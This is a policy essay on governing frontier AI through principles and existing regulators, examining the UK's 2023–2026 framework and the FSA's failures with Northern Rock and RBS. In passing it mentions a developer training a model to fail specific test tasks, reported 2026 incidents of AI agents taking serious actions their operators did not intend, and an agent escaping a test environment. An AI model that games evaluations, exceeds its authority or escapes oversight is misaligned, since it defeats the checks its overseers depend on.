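# Governing frontier AI through principles and existing regulators, and what finance, medicine and data protection show about the limits

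## What principles-based, regulator-led regulation is and what it assumes

Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broadly worded requirements. A principle states the required result, such as the fair treatment of customers, and leaves each firm to work out how to achieve it. A rule sets out in advance and in detail what a firm must do. A principle gets its meaning from guidance, enforcement and supervision. Supervision is a regulator's continuing scrutiny of a firm, as distinct from punishing breaches afterwards. The choice between principles and rules has a long history in financial regulation, accounting and tax law.

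Some governments, led by the United Kingdom, have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. The UK gave five broad principles to its existing regulators and left each to apply them in its own field, rather than passing a single AI law or creating a single AI regulator. This is called a regulator-led framework. Its appeal is that existing regulators know their fields. A new AI agency would not have the same knowledge of medicines as a medicines regulator.

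Frontier AI is difficult to regulate this way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems available. The systems that meet this definition change as the technology advances, and only a handful of companies have one at any given time. Such systems don't belong to any one sector, since the same model can draft a bank's letters, summarise a hospital's notes and look for security holes in software.

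The company that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. The difference matters because a regulator has legal authority only over the firms, products and activities in its remit, and lawmakers set most remits before general-purpose models existed. A bank that answers its customers with a chatbot is within the financial regulator's remit because it is a bank, but the developer of the model behind the chatbot usually is not.

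### How specific the requirement is, and who applies it

A regulator-led framework of principles combines a decision about how specific the requirements should be with a decision about who should apply them. These decisions are separate, though people often treat them as one. A parliament could give detailed AI rules to its existing regulators, or create a new AI agency and give it only principles to apply.

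Choosing between principles and detailed rules is a separate decision from choosing between existing regulators and a new body, and an argument for one does not support the other. Fast-changing technology is a reason to prefer principles, because detailed rules go out of date, but it is no reason to prefer the medicines regulator to a new body. A regulator's knowledge of its sector is a reason to use that regulator, but it has no bearing on how detailed the law should be. Critics also confuse the two decisions. Rewriting a regulator's principles as rules will not give it authority over developers if it has none.

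### From principle to rule

Take the idea that a developer should not release a dangerous model. A lawmaker could write it at three levels of detail:

- A developer must make sure that a frontier AI system is safe and secure before releasing it.
- Before release, a developer must test the system for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and must keep a written record of why the results justify release.
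- Before release, a developer must run the 200 tasks in Schedule 1 on the final version of the system, ten times each, and must not release it if it succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attempts.

The wording and figures are illustrative, though Schuett and colleagues give similar examples for the two ends of the range. An official could check compliance with the 200-task version quickly and with little argument. But it offers no protection against a danger missing from Schedule 1, and a developer that trained its model to fail those particular tasks would fully comply. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming a rule. The "safe and secure" version covers every danger, including those nobody has thought of, but the developer and regulator may disagree about what "safe" means and discover this only after the release. The middle version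 specifies the activity but lets the developer choose the method.

More precise rules do not always bring more certainty. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) gives the example of a rule that a broker must execute every customer order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule is simple to apply, but some customers would do better if the broker took longer, and a firm could bundle small orders together to escape it. Definitions and exceptions can deal with such cases, but each addition creates new gaps and inconsistencies, until readers are less sure of their position than before. Black argues that certainty comes from a shared understanding among the regulator, the firm and any tribunal that might decide a dispute, and that precise drafting helps to build this understanding up to a point. She therefore favours a tiered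 rulebook, with principles on top and detailed rules underneath where they are useful.

The right amount of detail can also differ from one requirement to the next, so calling a whole regime "principles-based" is always a simplification. Schuett and colleagues distinguish three layers where detail can be added: legislation, regulations that a public body issues under it, and voluntary technical standards. An Act might impose the general duty, a regulator might require testing, and a standards body might supply the test protocol. The balance also changes over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and also seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that these regulators started out knowing more than the industry,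 because the American military had developed nuclear technology first, whereas most of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies.

### What rules and principles cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic analysis of this choice, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while officials or courts decide the content of a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, when they judge what somebody did. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to find out in advance what good conduct would be. Standards cost more each time they are applied because every firm that wants to comply, and every official who judges it, has to work out the answer again. The more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for answering it once in a rule.

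Whether a rule or a principle is cheaper depends on how often it is applied. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on testing AI models costs £2 million to research, consult on and draft, and that each application costs the firm and regulator a combined £10,000. A principle costs £200,000 to write and £100,000 each time it is applied. After 20 applications both have cost £2.2 million in total, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

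| Over five years (illustrative) | Rule | Principle | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 applications, rule written once | £2.05m | £0.7m | Principle |
| 100 applications, rule written once | £3.0m | £10.2m | Rule |
| 100 applications, new version of the rule every year | £11.0m | £10.2m | Principle |

The last row assumes that each of the five versions costs as much as the first and that the principle's wording does not change. A rule is worth writing on these numbers only if each version lasts for roughly 20 to 22 applications. If later versions cost half as much as the first, the rule would be cheaper than the principle with up to eight versions, but more expensive with nine.

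Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, so each version of a detailed rule may get little use before it is obsolete. The cost argument for principles is therefore strong for developers, but much weaker for the many banks, hospitals and employers that deploy the models, where the same questions recur.

The calculation counts administrative costs but leaves out harm, and the harm from a single failure to notice that a model can help build a biological weapon would far exceed every figure in the table. Harm also matters in Kaplow's own analysis. He argues that people follow the law more closely when they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act, which counts in favour of rules. The comparison also assumes that the cost of taking care is public knowledge, but a developer knows far better than any regulator what a safeguard would cost it, and can exploit that advantage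 when arguing about what is reasonable.

Kaplow's "standard" is not quite the same as a principle. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when that detail is supplied. A broadly worded principle with thorough published guidance has much of its content before anyone acts, so it shares some of the advantages and disadvantages of a rule.

### Guidance, trust and enforcement

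Black doubts that principles do much on their own. She distinguishes "formal" principles-based regulation, in which the rulebook contains principles, from "substantive" principles-based regulation, in which the regulator and firms behave as its supporters hope, by discussing what the requirements are for, focusing on outcomes and sharing the work of interpretation. Either can exist without the other. British Columbia's securities commission adopted the practices even though the law containing its principles never came into force. Research that Black cites found almost identical principles and rules in the British and American accounting provisions relevant to Enron's collapse, and she attributes the difference between the two systems partly to how regulators applied them. "Full" principles-based regulation needs both the text and the practice. Black also describes a "polycentric" form, in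 which trade associations, consultants and other outsiders help to settle what the principles mean.

When principles-based regulation works, it lets a regulator punish misconduct that no specific rule covers. Black's example is a case brought against Citigroup by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. Five traders in the bank's London office used an electronic programme to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders closed at least one market and disrupted others for days. No specific rule forbade the strategy, since nobody had foreseen it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it surrender £9.96 million in profits, relying only on general duties to act with due care and to manage risk properly. This should be the most attractive feature of principles for anyone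 who worries that AI systems will do things no rule-writer imagined.

Black identifies seven paradoxes in principles-based regulation, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. Several start from what she calls interpretive risk, the chance that a firm reads a principle in good faith and the regulator later disagrees. Firms want guidance to reduce that risk, but guidance can accumulate until it confuses people. The FSA published so many speeches and papers about treating customers fairly that compliance staff and lawyers searched each one for hints of a change. Broad wording can also acquire a precise meaning that does not appear in the text. The rules of London's junior stock market did not specify what share of a company's stock had to be available to the public, but insiders knew that the exchange worked to a figure of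 at least 10 per cent. Firms unsure of what the regulator will accept may also all buy much the same compliance system from the same few consultants, which removes most of the flexibility that principles were meant to provide.

Other firms manage interpretive risk like any other business risk. They weigh non-compliance against its likely consequences, and ask whether they can get away with an action rather than whether it is right. Principles also make compliance departments' work harder, because staff have to exercise judgement where they once followed checklists. Black cites a survey by the accountancy firm PwC in which 30 per cent of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle. Strong departments may gain influence, but weak ones are liable to be overwhelmed.

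Enforcement has to be credible without being indiscriminate. If a regulator never acts on a principle, firms learn to ignore it. If it punishes every honest misreading, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into a rulebook. The conventional answer is to negotiate first, then impose increasingly heavy sanctions on firms that still do not comply. But principles give a reluctant firm more to argue about. A firm can dispute whether it has "a safe system of work" more easily than whether a fire door is the required size. A regulator without political backing may avoid such disputes altogether.

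This is why Black puts trust at the centre. The regulator must trust firms to aim beyond the minimum, and firms must trust the regulator to be clear and predictable. Principles can strengthen this trust, but they cannot work unless some of it already exists. Detailed rules suffer from many of the same problems, so this is not a case for them. After the financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of principles-based regulation had been badly damaged and that detailed rules had not fared much better.

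### Binding principles on developers

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin by requiring frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, and by setting rules for the few matters that are ready for them. They want regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. They think the regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

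A principle, as Schuett and colleagues use the term, can be much more specific than an instruction to be safe. For example, they would have the law require a "responsible capability scaling" policy and describe its purpose and main parts. Under such a policy, a developer names the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, tests its models for them, and commits to pause if it cannot put the safeguards in place. The law would not yet fix the thresholds or the tests, because experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities. But Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

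The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- A: the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- B: many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- C: developers are best placed to devise better ones.
- D: developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- E: regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- F: regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.
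- G: developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

A and B are reasons against detailed rules, and C is a reason to let developers choose their methods. G is a response to the common complaint that principles leave firms unsure what is required of them. G is more plausible for a few large AI companies than for small deployers.

D counts against principles, because Black thinks they need firms that want to do more than the minimum, and D assumes that developers' interests diverge from everyone else's. Close oversight would therefore have to replace much of the trust her account relies on. That makes the proposal depend heavily on E and F, which are in tension. It is plausible that judging a company's safety testing is easier than designing the tests from scratch, but a regulator with neither engineers nor access to the results could not tell a thorough evaluation from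 a well-written document. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions do not hold. But if the regulator lacks expertise, switching to rules would not solve the problem, because writing good rules takes expertise too. Building capacity is therefore the most urgent part of the proposal.

Schuett and colleagues want principles that legally bind developers, with a regulator checking compliance. Their proposal therefore does not endorse the British model, in which five non-binding principles set out what existing regulators should consider. Because these principles are addressed to regulators, developers cannot breach them. Regulators may turn them into duties on firms, but only as far as their existing powers allow.

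### Six questions for any regulator

How far existing powers go varies from regulator to regulator, and six questions bring out the differences.

1. Does the remit reach the source of the risk? When the danger lies in how a developer trained a model, authority over a bank that uses the model gives a regulator only indirect influence, through what the bank may buy and how it may use it.
2. Can the regulator see what it needs? Test results and evidence about safeguards are often proprietary. Unless the law gives the regulator a right to demand them, it depends on the developer's goodwill.
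3. Has it the staff? Principles call for case-by-case judgement, and somebody has to be qualified to make it.
4. Has it the powers? A regulator may be able to publish guidance and yet be unable to fine a developer, order changes to a model or stop a release.
5. How long does it take? Regulatory lag is the time from a new technology or incident to a decision that binds the firm concerned. If the developer has replaced the model twice by then, the decision may still guide later conduct, but it came too late to control that model.
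6. Who acts when a risk crosses sectors? A single fault in a widely used model can appear in banks, hospitals and schools in the same week. Each regulator may see only its own portion and wait for another to move, or several may act at once and give the developer conflicting instructions.

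## The United Kingdom's AI framework from 2023 to 2026

The British framework began in March 2023 as a white paper, a formal statement of government policy presented to Parliament. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government wanted the country to be an attractive place to build and use AI, and companies had told it that the existing law was uncertain and inconsistent. One AI product could fall under several regulators, each with its own legislation. In the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed that regulators keep their existing powers but all work from the same five principles.

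### The design of the framework

The five principles, in brief, are:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
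- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system.
- Contestability and redress: people harmed by an AI decision should have a way to challenge it.

The same principle can require different things in different fields. For a medicines regulator, safety might mean clinical evidence that a diagnostic tool works for every group of patients. For an energy regulator, it might mean that the grid keeps supplying power when a forecasting system fails.

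DSIT wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same model carries different risks depending on how it is used. For example, DSIT said that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from one giving medical advice. A single set of rules for chatbots would probably be too strict for summaries or too lax for medical advice.

DSIT gave the principles no legal force because it thought that new legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances. It expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. No government has introduced this duty. It would require regulators to consider the principles properly before making a decision, but a regulator could consider the safety principle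 and still do nothing.

A central team in government would support the regulators. It would assess risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators' remits, check whether the framework was working and help to run "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The team could identify a risk that no regulator covered, but had no power to address it.

In February 2024, DSIT published its response to the public consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It asked 13 regulators, including the Bank of England, the communications regulator Ofcom and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. It asked the same of the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. DSIT encouraged each of them to describe its work on the principles, the AI risks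 in its field, whether it had the skills it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months. DSIT also promised a steering committee and a review of gaps in regulators' powers.

### A hiring tool and its regulators

The 2024 response includes a hypothetical case about a tool built on another company's model. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys a recruitment tool from another British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The tool rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She gets no satisfactory explanation and brings a discrimination claim, and investigators find that the tool discriminates. Quantum Talent had built it on a powerful model from a company outside the UK, which had trained the model on biased records of past hiring.

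Ms Smith would normally bring her claim against the accountancy firm. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, might also take an interest, especially if the tool had rejected many similar candidates. But equality law is hard to apply to anyone except the organisation that used the tool. DSIT explained that the law commonly holds the last company in the chain liable and, in limited circumstances, the company immediately above it. Here those are the accountancy firm and Quantum Talent, with the model's developer one step further up.

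The application forms contain personal data, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, also has authority. It could ask the accountancy firm what legal basis it had for processing the forms and whether anyone had assessed the risks to candidates. It could also examine the decision under the rules on automated decision-making. New rules were in force by February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ICO's inquiry would naturally begin with the two British companies that handled Ms Smith's form.

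Other regulators can do less for Ms Smith. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces competition and consumer law, which applies to developers as well as deployers, but her complaint is not about competition or consumer protection. Recruitment takes place in every sector, so no sector regulator specialises in it, and the framework's main advantage, regulators' knowledge of their own fields, is of little use here.

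If Ms Smith wins, the accountancy firm pays compensation and stops using the tool, and Quantum Talent adjusts its software or switches to a different model. The foreign developer loses one customer at most. Its model, with the same bias, remains in other companies' hiring tools and perhaps in hospital systems. Neither the Equality and Human Rights Commission nor the ICO has had to examine how the developer trained the model.

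Liability further down the chain could still influence the developer. An employer that fears discrimination claims will want a fair tool, and its seller will then want a fair model. This works if buyers can detect the fault and switch suppliers. A large bank might manage it, but a small accountancy firm with an off-the-shelf product has little chance. Contracts can weaken the pressure further. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

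### The gap that DSIT identified

Ministers knew about this problem in 2024, when DSIT wrote that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". It added that these systems had the "least coverage by existing regulation while presenting some of the greatest potential risk".

DSIT pointed to two problems besides the way these systems cut across regulators' remits. Many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the models, and the organisations that use the models may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks. DSIT nevertheless kept its approach because it still believed that the risk from the large majority of AI systems depends on where and how people use them. For the few companies at the frontier, it proposed to examine binding requirements and to rely on voluntary commitments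 in the meantime.

The government did not want to legislate until it understood the risks better, since acting early might impose the wrong measures and make it hard to adapt. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a much weaker one against a broad duty on developers like the one Schuett and colleagues recommend. Such a duty would still have needed a regulator with the authority and staff to enforce it, and no existing regulator was an obvious candidate.

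Regulating AI at the point of use also misses harm that happens before anyone deploys a model. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took serious actions their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that all the incidents arose in testing or development environments. No bank or hospital was using the agents, so the regulators of those sectors had no deployer to hold responsible.

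### What the regulators received and did

DSIT admitted in 2024 that some regulators had the expertise to deal with AI but others were less prepared. It gave regulators £10 million to develop research and practical tools, as part of a package of more than £100 million that included £80 million for nine new AI research hubs.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, examined the arrangements shortly before the 2024 general election. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced its findings, the committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", even compared with just the UK revenues of the leading developers that regulators would have to hold to account. If the 13 regulators and the product safety office had shared the money equally, each would have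 received about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for one year at an illustrative cost of £100,000 each.

The government has built up much more expertise outside the regulators. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. AISI can test a model and advise ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to change anything. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO do have enforcement powers, but AI is only one of their many responsibilities.

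The regulators published their plans in 2024, and several have since become more specific. By February 2026 the ICO had produced a report on AI agents. In August the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice about the misuse of AI. According to *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026), the notice followed disciplinary cases in which solicitors had submitted AI-generated documents with invented case citations. The regulator reminded solicitors that they remain personally responsible for their work, and that relying on AI without proper checks can breach their professional duties.

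The framework works best on problems like invented citations in court filings. The regulator already knew what solicitors owe to a court and had a disciplinary system to enforce those duties, so it could act without a new AI law or agency. It also needed no authority over the developer, because solicitors can prevent the harm by looking up each citation, whichever model produced the document. Judging the harm in context also made sense, since an invented case is much more serious in a court filing than in a student's notes.

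Financial regulation offers some further support for relying on existing powers. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, told MPs in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the powers it already had. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the authority as not asking for new powers over AI, at least not yet, although Rathi thought the boundary of its remit might eventually have to move.

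The same Commons committee that criticised the £10 million agreed with its chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, that it was right to work through existing regulators. This endorsement carries more weight than the support DSIT reported from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the framework put no new duties on developers and so was easy for them to welcome. The committee's condition was that the next government be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed.

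The framework works well when the deployer can prevent the harm by taking care. For example, a solicitor can check a citation, and an employer can test a hiring tool for bias to some extent, though it may not find the cause. But a deployer can do nothing about a model that helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, or about an agent that escapes from its developer's test environment. Sector expertise is therefore a strong argument for the framework where deployers can prevent the harm, but it has very little force for these last two risks.

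### Labour's emphasis on growth

Labour kept the framework after winning the July 2024 general election. Its main AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of early 2025, made 50 recommendations for expanding the industry. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a law firm's summary of progress in the first year, lists computing capacity, investment in British AI and access to data among the main aims. The government also promised to work with regulators on their capabilities. In a February 2026 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan repeated the view that regulators should deal with nearly all AI where people use it.

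The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, included a Regulating for Growth Bill. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*, the bill would give leading regulators a statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core functions. Ministers could give them strategic directions on what growth means in each field. One regulator named as an example is the Health and Safety Executive, which was also among the 13 that DSIT asked for an AI plan. The bill would give it a legal mandate for growth, but the government would still only be asking it to apply the AI safety principle.

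The bill would also let companies test products, including AI, in sandboxes, which are real conditions with controls. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) quotes official notes that describe the sandboxes as a way to try AI where existing regulation slows innovation.

In June 2026 the government launched a more modest version without new legislation. This advisory AI Growth Lab helps companies understand how existing rules apply to their AI products, starting with legal services. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* names four participating bodies: the ICO, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the Legal Services Board. They will work with companies on problems that fall within more than one body's remit and look for unintended barriers in their own rules. Taking part does not give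 a company regulatory approval or change its legal obligations.

The lab is a sensible response to the complaint that prompted the white paper, which was that companies could not tell how several regulators' requirements fitted together. It could help Quantum Talent design a better product, but it gives the regulators no new authority over the developer of the underlying model.

Labour has changed what ministers ask regulators to do first, but it has not replaced enforcement with growth. The Conservatives' white paper was already "pro-innovation" and had already promised a sandbox. The Solicitors Regulation Authority joined the Growth Lab and issued its warning notice within about two months. The change in priorities could affect enforcement later, particularly if stopping an AI product would have a visible economic cost and the safety risk is uncertain.

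### The frontier AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the Labour government said it would seek to legislate to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", a step the Conservatives had only considered. Such legislation would have addressed the gap that DSIT had described five months earlier.

Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026, says that a draft bill was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024, but none appeared. The government then indicated that a consultation would begin in late autumn 2025, but that did not appear either. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, thought a draft could come in April or May 2026 if the consultation began in October. The King's Speech in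 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, just as the incidents with AI agents were making AI governance more urgent. In early August, Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). He announced no frontier AI bill in his September statement to Parliament. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support a backbench MP's bill to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but was "exploring" narrower action.

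A week later a government spokesperson said that ministers should not "assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) took this as a sign that rules for developers might follow. The statement is weaker than DSIT's of February 2024, which described a gap in the law as it then stood, whereas the spokesperson said the framework might become inadequate as capabilities advanced. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

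Narayan also argued that existing law was stricter than people realised. At Labour's party conference he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres for it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put the claim to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, which is very different from a ban on training.

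The claim would not close the gap even if it were correct. The developer in DSIT's hiring case trained its model abroad, and British companies and public bodies use models from American developers every day. Breese gives the real example of Getty Images, a picture agency that sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty at first alleged that the company had infringed copyright by training on its pictures, but abandoned that part of the case after accepting that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A law that discourages training in Britain does not give British regulators control over models trained abroad.

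By October the government was considering changes to a cyber security bill that was already before Parliament and mainly concerns operators of essential services. Narayan said in a speech that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also pointed out that any requirement to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

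Parliamentary pressure increased in November, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for an AI safety bill and a separate regulator. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI, Burnham took personal charge of the issue. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he has committed to pushing for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The summit will take place three years and four months after the King's Speech that first promised requirements for developers, and pushing for safeguards is a looser commitment than the legislation promised then.

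## Britain's principles-based financial regulation before and after the 2008 crisis

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013, put broad principles at the centre of how it regulated a fast-moving industry, long before anyone proposed this approach for AI. It had advantages that regulators applying the AI framework lack. Its principles legally bound firms, it could fine a firm or withdraw its permission to operate, and British banks were clearly within its remit. Even so, in 2008 the government had to nationalise Northern Rock and take a large stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). If principles caused those failures, the case for using them to regulate AI developers is much weaker.

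### The FSA's regime

The FSA's rulebook opened with 11 Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or two long. Among other things, they required a firm to act with integrity, keep adequate financial resources, manage its risks properly, deal openly with the regulator and treat its customers fairly (Principle 6). Several thousand pages of more detailed rules followed, as Black notes, and European legislation limited how far the FSA could reduce them.

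The FSA wanted to rely more on the principles. In April 2007 it published "Principles-based regulation: Focusing on the outcomes that matter", and Compliance Week reported that it planned to reassess 80 per cent of its rules by the end of the following year. It had sensible reasons, since detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products and senior managers could not navigate them. It also had a commercial motive. London was competing with New York for financial business, and Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in that contest.

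Alongside the principles, the FSA used risk-based supervision. It assessed how likely trouble was at each firm and how much harm the firm's failure would do, then assigned its staff accordingly. Firms that could show good internal controls and cooperated with the regulator received less intensive supervision, which the FSA called a "regulatory dividend".

Regulators can't watch all firms equally closely, so they have to rank them. But the ranking depends on information that comes from supervision. Once the FSA had judged a bank safe, it looked at the bank less often and was less likely to learn that it had been wrong.

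The principles and the risk system also had little to do with each other. According to Black, separate parts of the FSA developed them at about the same time, and the risk system's indicators made no use of the principles. Supervisors used the risk system to decide where to look, and the FSA applied the principles later, when it was considering whether to punish someone.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had grown very quickly, depended less on customers' deposits than most banks did. It relied mainly on wholesale funding (money borrowed from other financial institutions and investors) and securitisation (bundling mortgages and selling investors the right to the repayments). A mortgage can last 25 years, but much wholesale borrowing has to be renewed within months. In August 2007 investors stopped buying mortgage debt, and Northern Rock could no longer renew its funding.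 When news got out that the Bank of England had agreed to lend to it, depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* called this the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee blamed the directors above all, for a "reckless business model".

The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, and published their findings in March 2008. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" supervision meetings with the bank, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of those seven, five took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007.

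Three heads of department were responsible for supervising the bank in just over two and a half years. Until June 2006 it was supervised by a department that dealt mainly with insurance companies. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and in February 2007 it was grouped with the other deposit-taking banks.

In early 2006 an FSA panel carried out its periodic review of Northern Rock's risks. It decided that the bank deserved the lightest supervision available and lengthened the gap before the next major review from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The panel had no financial analysis because the FSA did not require supervisors to provide any. A simple comparison with other banks would have shown fast growth, thin margins and heavy reliance on wholesale markets. *Risk lessons from the FSA* adds that the review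 marked only a few matters for continuing attention, one of which was an impending retirement.

The auditors could not fully establish what had happened before that review. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, explains that supervisors had failed to keep the usual records, and *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that key meetings went unrecorded. The missing notes mattered more because three heads of department oversaw the bank in succession, and each new team had little to go on except the previous team's conclusion that the bank was safe.

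Different wording in the rulebook would probably not have helped. Firms already had to keep adequate financial resources, and a bank that could not survive a few months' closure of the wholesale markets plainly did not meet that requirement. The supervisors did not ask whether Northern Rock could survive one. The FSA maintained that even proper supervision might not have changed the outcome. That is probably right for the summer of 2007, because a bank cannot replace its main source of funding in a few weeks. It is less convincing for 2005 or early 2006, when supervisors still had time to make Northern Rock grow more slowly or borrow for longer periods.

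The FSA reached much the same conclusion about what had gone wrong. Walsh (2008) reported that it planned to add 100 supervisory staff, bringing the total to more than 600, and to create a group of specialists for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Its board meanwhile confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" in an announcement that Mondo Visione published as *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

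### The Royal Bank of Scotland

RBS is a harder case for defenders of the regime, because its supervisors largely did what the FSA expected of them. The bank ran out of money in October 2008, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA's report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concluded that, with one exception, the regulator's failings lay in its overall approach to supervising large banks rather than in how the team carried it out.

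Under that approach, supervisors checked that a bank had proper decision-making procedures and mostly left the decisions alone. *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants* quotes Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, as saying that nobody saw it as the regulator's function "to question the overall business strategy of the institution". The results are clearest in RBS's 2007 purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which it led with two partners and paid for mainly with borrowed money. RBS knew remarkably little about what it was buying, as the information it received from ABN AMRO in April 2007 amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD".

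The FSA had no formal power to approve or reject the takeover and no established procedure for examining one. It could probably have obstructed the deal indirectly, and the Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* later argued that it should have. A regulator that has to improvise its authority against a large bank during a contested takeover needs confidence and political support, and the FSA had little political support. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, had written to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to assure him that the FSA spent only a fraction of what American regulators did on supervising banks of similar size, apparently expecting Blair to welcome this.

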